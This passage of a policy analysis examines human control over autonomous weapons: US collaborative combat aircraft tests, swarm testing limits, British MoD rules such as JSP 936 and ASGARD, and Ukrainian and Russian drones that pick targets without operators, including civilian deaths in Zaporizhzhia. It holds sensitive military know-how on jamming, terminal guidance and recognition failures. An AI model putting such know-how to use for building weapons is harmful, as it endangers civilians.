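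The Fury fired its first air-to-air missile in July (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). The Vengeance followed at the end of November, firing at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Rogoway reports that earlier flights with dummy weapons had checked the data link and whether the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely. These are sensible first steps, but firing at a digital target in secluded airspace shows only that the aircraft can release a missile on command. It gives little evidence of whether the aircraft could tell a friend from an enemy in a crowded sky.

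Teamwork with pilots is at an earlier stage. In *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, Trevithick (2026) explains that by September the Vengeance was flying with crewed fighters, but teaming trials had not yet begun. TWZ has also reported the first flight in which an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit. The Air Force is now testing, among other things, how pilots should control these aircraft.

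Fan-out shows why the question is hard. If flying and fighting take 80 per cent of a pilot's attention, the remaining 20 per cent is enough for only one drone that needs a sixth of the pilot's attention. To direct several, the pilot would have to rely on drones that need much less attention, and would see much less of what each one did. The Air Force wants at least 500 of the aircraft in service by 2032, a goal its secretary, Troy Meink, announced in September (Stassis (2026), in *Vengeance and Fury*). The Air Force expects them to take on many of the missions that crewed fighters now fly.

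### Why interacting machines are hard to test

Engineers can test a single drone by putting it through a list of situations. In a swarm, each drone's situation includes what the others are doing. If each drone can be in one of four states, such as searching, attacking, returning or out of contact, ten drones have about a million possible combinations and twenty have about a trillion. Most are harmless, but testers do not know in advance which are harmful.

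Some faults appear only when there are many machines. In OFFSET, launching a large group at once often left vehicles blocking each other's paths. The operator had to nudge them if they failed to resolve this themselves. The simulated vehicles in the same shifts could not get blocked, so a mission that ran smoothly with them might still have jammed with real ones.

Testers also need many missions to rule out rare faults. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one mission in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent missions in a row without it. The OFFSET team completed twenty shifts in its final exercise. Simulation can supply thousands more missions, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulator matches the real world. Once the model is retrained, the earlier missions are evidence about a version no longer in use.

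For this reason, testers probably cannot meet Directive 3000.09's requirement for realistic testing by trying out everything a swarm might do. A more practical approach is to test a few firm limits thoroughly, such as a rule that no weapon may fire outside a boundary, and to accept more uncertainty about the swarm's behaviour within those limits.

### Boundaries, deadlines and abort commands

Limits of this kind give the commander back some of the predictability that adaptation removes.

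| Limit | What it can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the area | Knowledge of where harm can occur, if navigation works | Knowledge of who or what will be inside |
| Deadline | Some confidence that the planners' information is still valid | A say in what happens before the deadline |
| Abort command | The chance to change a decision | Control of a machine that does not receive it, or of a weapon that has already struck |

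A boundary worked well in OFFSET when both teams flew at once. DARPA gave each team half the town, and one operator said the two "largely ignored" each other. But the boundary could not stop the teams from interacting through the software, where the large number of position reports from the other swarm slowed the operators' display.

The time limit on an attack has to be short compared with the interval between the operator's checks on each drone. If an operator oversees 100 drones and checks each one every 17 minutes, a ten-minute limit would end many attacks before the operator had checked the drone once. It would still keep the attack close in time to the commander's decision.

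The abort command is the only one of these limits that lets a person respond to something new, but it is also the most fragile. On a very windy afternoon at Fort Campbell, some of the drones began falling soon after launch, probably because the wind had tilted them beyond their set limits. The operator could not recall the rest at once because the display was not receiving their positions, and the recall orders began about six minutes after launch. On another occasion, the positions were at least half a minute old, and an operator later said "we were flying blind". A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in half a minute.

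Engineers can make machines stop or return automatically when they lose contact. This protects people on the ground if the machines are armed, but it also lets an enemy defeat the swarm by jamming it. The pressure to remove this safeguard will therefore be greatest in wars where communication links are least reliable. In Ukraine, this pressure has already led to drones that recognise targets for themselves.

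### Synthesized command and control

Another response is to build the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and weights that shape everything the system does. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, an American military college, proposed this in May 2026 in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that a person who approves only the final strike acts too late, because software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and that asking for approval at every step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

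They describe this with an analogy to sound. A system's behaviour, A(f), has slow parts, such as the mission's aims and policy limits, and fast parts, such as reactions to a new threat. A weighting function, W(f), works like the equaliser on a stereo and turns each part up or down. The result is the behaviour that people would actually see:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

In a quiet area full of civilians, W(f) might damp the fast reactions. Under missile attack it might let them through.

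The diagnosis is good and matches the British ministry's warning about the illusion of a human decision. Some of the remedy is practical, since engineers can already program a boundary or a list of protected buildings and test whether the system respects it. The mathematics adds much less. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the "frequency" of a decision, and they define S(f) as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in their diagram's caption. They report no trials.

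Sorting behaviour by speed is also a problem, because speed is a poor guide to importance. A surrender is sudden and local, so a system that damped its fast reactions to stay close to the mission's aims might fail to hold its fire when someone surrenders. Choosing the weights would also mean judging proportionality in advance. In practice, engineers might make that judgement, and the commander might not understand what the weights imply.

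OFFSET had already tried a modest version of the idea. The team wrote mission plans beforehand and divided them into phases, each of which began only when the operator gave a signal. This added little to the workload and kept a person involved at the main turning points. But the operators had no real way to amend a plan when new intelligence arrived, so they had to write new orders by hand, the part of the job they found most tiring. Pritchard (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art*, had argued that commanders must be able to move between tighter and looser forms of "grip" on AI. Synthesized command and control would have to let commanders do this and give them enough time to do it.

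## British policy and practice since 2022

Britain's 2018 concept described how people and machines might fight together but set no conditions for particular weapons. Since 2022 the Army has published a timetable for building human-machine teams, and the Ministry of Defence has adopted a standard for human control and rules for approving military AI. The ministry is also spending heavily on software that finds targets and passes them to weapons faster than staff could before. How much control people keep depends partly on whether they use the time saved to check targets or to attack more of them.

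### The Army's three kinds of team

The British Army set out its approach to robotics in 2022. It expects its human-machine teams to change as the technology improves and soldiers come to trust it. In "enhanced" teams, soldiers control the machines closely and use them as tools. In "integrated" teams, soldiers give the machines tasks, and the Army designs its units around both. In "supervised" teams, the machines outperform people, who only need to supervise them "to retain meaningful human control".

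The last stage is the least convincing. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that someone slower and less capable than a machine is poorly placed to notice its mistakes. Supervision amounts to control only if the supervisor has something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information about the target.

The British Army planned to equip a light brigade with robots by 2025, build brigades around them by 2030 and spread them throughout a division by 2035. It wanted to start with robots for supply and information, then move on to more lethal ones. Like the American army, it wants robots to face danger before soldiers do ("metal before flesh").

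Commanders are to remain wholly accountable for what the machines do, and every system is to keep a "safety catch". A rifle's safety catch relies on the soldier holding the rifle, so a robot out of radio contact would need a built-in limit, such as a boundary it cannot fire across. Such a limit helps only with dangers that somebody foresaw.

An illustration of the future battlefield labels one armed ground robot "engagement authorised". Another label gives a target's coordinates and "25% collateral damage". The labels don't show who authorised the engagement, or whether 25% is a probability or a share of something. Though only an illustration, it shows how easily a display can reduce a judgement about proportionality to a number.

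### Context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) made human-machine teaming the default way to use AI, citing the 2018 concept. It also introduced the standard of context-appropriate human involvement for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, but the ministry also accepts "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", which could include the type of target, the area and the time allowed. It argues that constant supervision would sometimes do harm, for example on a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles too fast for anyone to react to.

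The Ministry of Defence now rejects weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. This standard depends on what people do, whereas the 2018 promise depended on what a machine understands. The ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

However, the standard does not specify how much people have to do. An officer who tells a drone to attack any tank within an area of 100 square kilometres over the next six hours has set its parameters. The policy sets no maximum area or duration that would rule this out. It leaves the right degree of autonomy and type of control to be decided case by case.

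The policy also commits the ministry to five ethical principles for AI, which require staff to consider its effects on people, make someone responsible for it, understand it well enough, reduce bias and harm, and show that it is reliable. Lawyers must also review every new weapon. An ethics panel helped draft the principles. Its members included Merel Ekelhof, whose account of NATO targeting challenged the focus on the pilot, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. But the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

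### Who approves military AI

The Ministry of Defence turned these principles into instructions for its staff in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The rules cover everything from personnel software to weapons, including software that only advises a commander.

| Stage | What staff must do |
|---|---|
| Start of a project | Take legal advice, assess the ethical risk and identify everyone the AI could affect, including the targets of an attack |
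| Design | Analyse which tasks people and AI will do in each mode, and show that people stay accountable and in control |
| Testing | Keep training and verification data separate; show how the AI behaves in normal, borderline and unexpected conditions |
| Handover to users | Have the receiving organisation's responsible officer understand and accept the risk |
| Use | Monitor the AI and its surroundings; withdraw it for review if it behaves unacceptably |
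| Retraining or update | Test both old and new behaviour, and work out how the risk has changed |

The level of approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk, which staff rate by likelihood and impact. The second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, approves projects rated critical or severe, although ministers do so in exceptional cases. Projects rated major go to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation responsible for the project, such as the Army, handles approval for those rated moderate or minor.

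Staff rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. This is a serious weakness when the system is applied to weapons, because the safeguard is often a person. Under this system, the rule that kept Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 could have lowered the battery's risk rating, even though the rule failed the first time an officer misjudged what an order would do. An optimistic view of the operator can therefore keep a weapon from reaching the senior officials who might have questioned that view.

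The ministry singles out AI that applies physical force for "special attention", but the second permanent secretary has to approve such weapons only if their rating is high enough.

Testing matters even more because the ministry accepts that individual AI decisions may be impossible to explain. It relies instead on evidence of overall performance, and expects more confidence where failure would do more harm. This is reasonable if the tests resemble the battlefield, but a program that recognises wolves by the snow behind them will do well in any test where only the wolves are in snow. JSP 936 partly addresses this problem by calling for verification data from separate sources where possible.

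JSP 936 recommends some of the most useful checks but does not require them. It says an expert "should" check AI output that supports a risky decision, using "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations. The ministry also calls the whole document an "aiming point" because many of the necessary tools are still in development.

Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, with evidence, that it uses AI ethically. All of them had appointed an officer by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The toolkit for rating risks, the second part of *JSP 936*, is available to project teams but not to the public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves each level of risk, but not how staff decide the level.

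### The Lords and the government's answer

A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023, before JSP 936 appeared. It heard 35 witnesses and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee found that the government's aim of being "ambitious, safe and responsible" had "not lived up to reality", according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which had given evidence. The committee also wanted the government to win public confidence and democratic endorsement for its use of AI in weapons.

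Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) answers the recommendations in turn.

| What the committee wanted | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control at every stage, especially when selecting and attacking targets | Agreed, but the controls will vary with the weapon and its use |
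| Operators who know a weapon well enough to overrule it | Agreed, though they need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Proof that legal reviews work for weapons that learn, with thresholds for a new review | A material change would call for a new review; no thresholds given |
| Testing standards for autonomous weapons | Will review existing standards and update them where necessary |
| Comparison of autonomous weapons with human-operated ones | Will do research, but gives priority to improving the human-machine team |
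| Independent audits of training data | Will look at inspection and transparency terms in contracts |
| Better protection against interference and enemy autonomous weapons | Work is under way |
| A new international agreement | Existing law is effective; talks should continue |
| An effort to ban AI from nuclear command and communications | People will keep political control of nuclear weapons; no commitment to a ban |
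| Yearly figures for spending on military AI | Hard to separate from the cost of larger programmes |
| A more open ethics panel that covers autonomous weapons | Will publish minutes; the panel's remit already covers them |
| More time and information for Parliament | Will share suitable information, within the limits of secrecy |
| Engagement with the public | Will attend events and talk to outside groups, but the ministry seldom consults the public at large |
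| An independent committee to overhaul the buying of AI | Will consider using outside experts |
| Better pay or secondments for AI specialists | Will explore allowances and exchanges with industry |

The committee proposed to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. This is close to the American definition. The government objected that many people would treat any official definition as the first step towards a ban, which it called a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also feared that a definition would cover weapons that could act alone but whose users never allowed them to.

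The first objection is weak, because the United States has had a definition since 2012 and has still opposed a treaty. The second is a real difficulty, as Anduril's Altius drone shows, but the government could have defined autonomy by how people use a weapon rather than by what the weapon can do. Without a definition, the promise that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons is hard to check.

Nine months later the ministry defined autonomous systems in general for internal use in JSP 936, although the government had refused to adopt an official definition for autonomous weapons. Under the JSP 936 definition, an autonomous system acts on high-level goals and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight.

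The response adds some detail to the 2022 standard. A weapon might have more autonomy at sea or in fast air defence than in a complicated urban area. Human involvement can come before an attack, through testing and training, or during it, through targeting procedures and monitoring. The government also counts investigations and software updates after an attack as human involvement, though these may prevent later mistakes but give nobody control over the attack itself.

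### How officers are to decide with machines

In 2024 the ministry's concept writers were considering how commanders should make decisions with machines, in preparation for a joint concept note on command and control planned for late that year. They placed decisions on a scale from those made by people alone to those made by machines alone. In the middle, the commander supplies the goals, context and limits, and software analyses the data and recommends what to do. A decision's place on the scale depends on the time available, the quality of the data, the law, the stakes and how far the commander trusts the software.

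People can most easily judge how far to trust a machine when they can check its output. A driver can compare a navigation instruction with a street sign, but a commander has no similar check on a recommendation that draws on thousands of sensor reports, and the software often cannot explain it. Missing data is a harder problem still, because an experienced officer may suspect that the enemy is hiding something, while software is less able to work out what the gaps might contain. The concept therefore treats uncertain situations as work for people, who can draw on intuition and experience.

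They also argue that a good result does not make a decision good unless the person who made it can justify it, take responsibility for it and learn from mistakes. But they do not say who would answer for an error by an AI model. The government had told the Lords that responsibility can never pass to a machine. This means that some person is always responsible, but it does not settle whether that is the commander, the operator or the engineer. Under JSP 936, the ministry's staff must decide this for each system before anyone uses it.

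The 2018 concept remained part of this thinking. The Ministry of Defence still listed it among the references for JSP 936 in November 2024.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The Strategic Defence Review, which the government published in 2025, called for a Digital Targeting Web by 2027, with a first usable version in 2026. The web will connect "sensors" that detect targets, "deciders" who choose a response, and "effectors", such as aircraft or artillery, that carry it out. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations and announced £1 billion for the web, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

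The government's Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 gave the web another £1.8 billion (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK DIP 2026*). The ministry plans to spend £740 million on connecting sensors, deciders and effectors by the financial year 2029/30. It expects to invest at least £17 billion in the web and its underlying networks between 2030 and 2035.

By March 2026 British commandos had tested a first version in Norway, and the ministry planned to improve it by the end of the year. Progress may still be slow. POST notes that the underlying network programme has run behind schedule, and RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* doubts the delivery targets, partly because the programme lacks measures of what it achieves. The investment plan also came late, and Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that three people served as defence secretary that summer.

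### ASGARD

The Army's main contribution to the web is Project ASGARD, which links soldiers, drones, headquarters and weapons through software that helps find targets and choose how to attack them. The defence secretary announced it in October 2024. The ministry signed contracts in January 2025, and soldiers had a prototype four months later, according to UK Defence Journal's *British Army unveils lethal ASGARD targeting system*. After soldiers tried it in a NATO exercise in Estonia, officials said decisions that had taken hours now took minutes. In *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the ministry promised that such technology would help make the Army ten times more lethal over ten years.

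In May 2026 the Army used ASGARD to run a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of troops. A headquarters in a London Underground station directed units in Estonia and handled about ten terabytes of data a day. General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in June that a corps could now complete a planning cycle in one hour instead of 72 and strike ten times as many targets a day. InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), which relays a Business Insider account, reports that Walker joked about not knowing what the planners would do with the other 71 hours.

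They could spend some of those hours checking targets, but the Army says the gain is in how many targets it can hit. Suppose a staff spends 30 minutes checking each of 40 targets a day. If the same staff has to check 400 in the same time, each target gets three minutes. The Army could avoid this by adding staff, or by giving quick approval only to targets that are plainly military, such as a rocket launcher that is firing.

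Speed can also help people keep control. If ten minutes rather than ten hours pass between the last look at a target and the attack, a family has less time to move in next door. The shorter gap helps only if somebody takes that last look and can still cancel the attack.

In November 2026 the Army connected ground robots to ASGARD for the first time, during an exercise in Kenya. Two tracked robots from ARX Robotics acted as forward scouts, and the network also included HX-2 attack drones (Szondy, 2026, *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*). The reported tenfold gain in targeting speed is the manufacturer's own figure (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*). It measures the time from detecting a target to acting on it, so it is not evidence that people chose targets more accurately.

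Walker also said that ASGARD changes every eight to twelve weeks. This lets the Army fix faults quickly. But under JSP 936, whenever an update changes the AI, testers have to check that it has not lost old abilities or gained unwanted ones. Officers also have to relearn when to trust the software. The Army would need to do both several times a year without falling behind.

### What the ministry has published about the human step

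The ministry describes the web as support for human decisions, and its policy requires meaningful human control. POST gives two hypothetical examples of the web in use. In one, a ship detects drones approaching a British base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, a radar detects a possible tank. The network alerts a commander to a nearby drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in range, but POST does not mention who approves the attack.

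Public claims about ASGARD concern speed, range and numbers of targets. They omit how long an officer spends on each target, how often officers reject the software's proposals, and how often the software is wrong. They also omit the system's risk rating under JSP 936 and who approved it. Some of this information could help an enemy, but a rejection rate from an exercise would probably reveal little to them, and it would be one of the better signs of whether officers were really deciding. If officers approved 399 of 400 proposals after spending three minutes on each, it would mean either that the software was extremely good or that the check was a formality.

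In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for not recording civilian harm. This also matters for the human step in targeting, because without such records nobody can tell whether faster targeting has made attacks more or less accurate. In an earlier article, *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) also objects to secrecy and to the ministry's reliance on private contractors.

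Official pressure is mostly towards speed. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announces a taskforce to get AI to the front line quickly. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists six challenges that the ministry sets industry, including "making decisions faster" and providing skills and training. The training could help officers question the software if it gives them practice in doing so.

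### One weapon under two standards

Suppose a brigade launches a dozen attack drones to destroy mobile rocket launchers in a valley of 50 square kilometres. The commander specifies the model of launcher and limits the attack to that area and to two hours. Hills block the radio signal, so nobody can watch the drones or call them back after launch.

These drones are autonomous weapons under the American directive of 2023, because a model of launcher is a type of target rather than a specific target group. No exemption applies, since nobody is supervising them. Senior officials would have to approve the drones twice, unless the deputy secretary of defence waived the reviews. The commander's planning could still count as an appropriate level of human judgment.

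British officials would ask whether the commander's involvement suits the context, without having to decide whether the drones are autonomous. Setting the target type, area and time could be enough involvement. The case for approval is fairly good if the valley is empty, but much worse if farmers there drive trucks that resemble the launchers. The second permanent secretary would see the project only if its risk rating were severe or critical. If staff judged that the limits on area and time reduced the risk to moderate, the Army could approve it alone.

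Now suppose the drones have a reliable link and can attack a launcher only after an operator has looked at it and selected it. The United States would class them as semi-autonomous and require no senior review. Britain would still require an ethical risk assessment, both for the drones and for any AI that proposes launchers to the operator. The British rules therefore cover more of the process, but the American rules are firmer about who must approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

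If the brigade later wanted to use the original drones in a town, both countries would have reason to reassess them. JSP 936 requires staff to re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context changes, and the American directive requires a new review if the new surroundings fall outside the weapon's original approval. Neither standard sets a numerical limit on area or time, so officials in either country could decide that a smaller area and a shorter deadline were enough.

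## Drones that recognise their own targets: Ukraine, 2022–2026

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies in Ukraine have come to rely on cheap drones that a pilot flies into the target while watching live video. Both have also learned to jam these drones, and one response has been to give them software that can finish an attack without the pilot. The software usually follows a target that a person has picked, but some newer drones reportedly pick their own.

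### Why jamming encourages autonomy

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio, and a jammer can drown out the signal with noise. The link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, because armies put jammers beside what they want to protect and a drone that drops behind trees or buildings may lose its line of sight to the pilot. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, a drone without software to guide it will probably miss.

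Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem. The pilot marks the target while the link still works, and onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, such software raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 to around 70–80 per cent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

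These figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results. They are at least consistent with each other, since a drone that hits 15 per cent of the time needs about seven attempts per hit, and one that hits 75 per cent needs about 1.3. But "hit" is a loose term, because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point. The figures also don't measure whether the pilot marked the right target.

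Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, by August 2026 both sides had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen, though they were experimenting with uses beyond this.

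A drone can also resist jamming without autonomy, by trailing a glass fibre that carries the video and the commands. There is then no radio signal to jam, and the pilot stays in control until impact. FPV drones of this kind are already in use around Kharkiv, and Russia is testing a longer-range version, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot.

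Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has reason to want autonomy even where jamming is weak. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while flying a drone by hand used to take extensive practice. This makes it easier to find operators, but half an hour is very little time to learn when the software is likely to be wrong.

### Three degrees of recognition

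Software can track a marked target without identifying it. The operator marks part of the video image, and the software searches each new frame for the same pattern and steers the drone towards it. The software can lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle driving past, but a person chose the original target.

Software recognises a class of object, such as trucks, using a model trained on labelled pictures. It detects an object, classifies it and then tracks it. Each classification is a guess with a confidence score, and somebody has to set the minimum score for accepting it. A low threshold finds more real targets but also more false ones. The software may only highlight objects on a screen and leave the choice to the operator, but it can also select which object to hit at a place the operator has picked, such as a fuel tank at a particular depot.

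A drone that searches an area uses the same kind of recognition, but the operator picks only a zone and a class of object, and the drone attacks anything of that class it finds. Drones that search for their own targets are older than modern AI. Just Security points out that by the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters. The Harpy had an easier task, because a military radar signal is much better evidence of a military target than the shape of a truck.

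The four questions about control have different answers in each case.

| Question | Tracking a marked target | Recognising a class at a chosen place | Searching an area for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the operator know about the likely effects? | What the target and its surroundings looked like on video just before | What earlier intelligence showed about the place | What is usually in the area, and how often the software is wrong |
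| What has the operator approved? | One object | One place and a type of object | Any object of that type in the zone |
| How much time passes before impact? | Usually seconds or a few minutes | Up to the whole flight | The flight and the search |
| Can the operator still stop it? | Until the link fails | Only if the drone has a working link | Only if the drone has a working link |

The time that drones fly autonomously varies widely. CSIS describes a Ukrainian product, ZIR, that locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away and can operate autonomously up to 3 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds and 3 kilometres in just under two minutes. A drone that flies 40 kilometres by itself at the same speed takes 24 minutes, long enough for a bus to arrive at the target and its passengers to get off.

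Under the American directive, a drone that tracks a marked target is semi-autonomous and one that searches an area is autonomous, but a drone that recognises a type of object at a chosen place is harder to classify. It is arguably semi-autonomous if the operator chose a depot as the target and the software only chooses where to hit it. But if the operator wanted to destroy a fuel tank and left the choice of tank to the software, the drone has selected the target.

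### Operation Spiderweb and the V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia, in an attack it called Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal, use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. The attack is well established, but it is less clear how many drones had to complete it without an operator, or whether the software ever chose between aircraft.

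Even if it did, the conditions were unusually favourable. Parked military aircraft are large, distinctive and military by nature, and people had picked the airfields beforehand. Spiderweb is good evidence that software can help people carry out a carefully planned attack, but poor evidence of how the software would perform among civilian vehicles.

The evidence about the V2U, a Russian drone that dives into its target, is more contested. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. But an analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes the same type of machine vision as terminal targeting, "essentially functioning as a self-guiding warhead", which would not require the drone to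 choose its own target.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, took a middle view. He said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that the Russians had spent several years trying to test the V2U and train its neural network, and that he thought they had succeeded. The drone was therefore probably designed to choose targets, but none of these accounts identifies a strike in which it did.

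### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human involvement after launch. Its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, said a military unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, which relays the story, the quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets.

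Nobody could watch or recall them. "There is no connection to the drone at all", Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and he said the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". He also said the unit never used the method more widely.

Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. The ten drones sent back no video, and finding bodies afterwards on an active front does not prove what killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim rests on his account and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, according to another article in Small Wars Journal. Still, the report is plausible, because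 the technology it describes is not exotic and he played down the test's importance.

Accounts of those rules differ. The first Small Wars Journal article states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but Ukraine openly uses terminal guidance, so the ban cannot be that broad. The defence industry sources cited by dev.ua describe a narrower ban on using AI in the final stage against enemy personnel. Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said its forces are testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. The two statements are compatible only if testing a weapon in a war does not count as fielding it.

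The Bakhmut test also may not have been the first of its kind. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, says a person carries out such strikes.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times, citing the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, reported on 24 August that the drone had been operating autonomously. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first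 civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In March 2025 she had said in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made largely of plywood. Russia normally flies it by radio, but Ukraine says Russia had been testing an AI version in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, Beskrestnov warned that the Russians were now using this version in large numbers. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "A UAV detector no longer saves you". Soldiers and civilians carry detectors that pick up a drone's radio signals, and the AI version sends none.

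Nobody appears to have been steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. According to Ukrainian officials, the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see terrain images for navigation and code listing the types of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

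Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The company denied selling them in Russia but said they were widely available from resellers. The evidence that nobody was steering is strong, but outsiders have less evidence about what the software chose, because that depends on code that Ukrainian experts examined.

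Investigators believe that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to find a propane tank by itself. Before reaching one, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. The immediate failure was in flying, so the deaths are not evidence that the software mistook people for a target. A piloted drone could have hit the same building.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths, and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true, but they also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect civilians, and a propane explosion could have killed more people than the crash did. People decided to attack that place, and they are responsible for that decision whatever the drone did next. Autonomy removed the chance for a pilot to see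 people there and turn away, though that chance protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them.

Soon afterwards, Ukraine shot down an AI Molniya for the first time, using interceptor drones because the Molniya had no radio link to jam. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its Claude model to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of FPV attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026).

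### How recognition fails

Both armies set up inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and hide the real ones. CSIS lists these decoys among the main problems for target recognition, but also reports that AI can detect decoys and camouflage that fool people. Both can be true because a model trained on pictures of one kind of decoy may be very good at spotting that kind but fail to recognise another. Each army can keep changing its decoys, so developers have to keep collecting new pictures. A decoy placed near a house can put civilians in danger, while one in an empty field only wastes the drone that attacks it.

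Conditions that differ from the training data cause similar errors. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make camera images worse, and objects in towns are often partly hidden. Ukrainian companies often train small models on small sets of pictures, some from social media, because small models run on cheap chips and are quick to update. A small set is less likely to include a burnt-out truck, a tractor under a tarpaulin or a tank seen from an unusual angle. A model trained on it may also be unable to tell the two armies apart, since both use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

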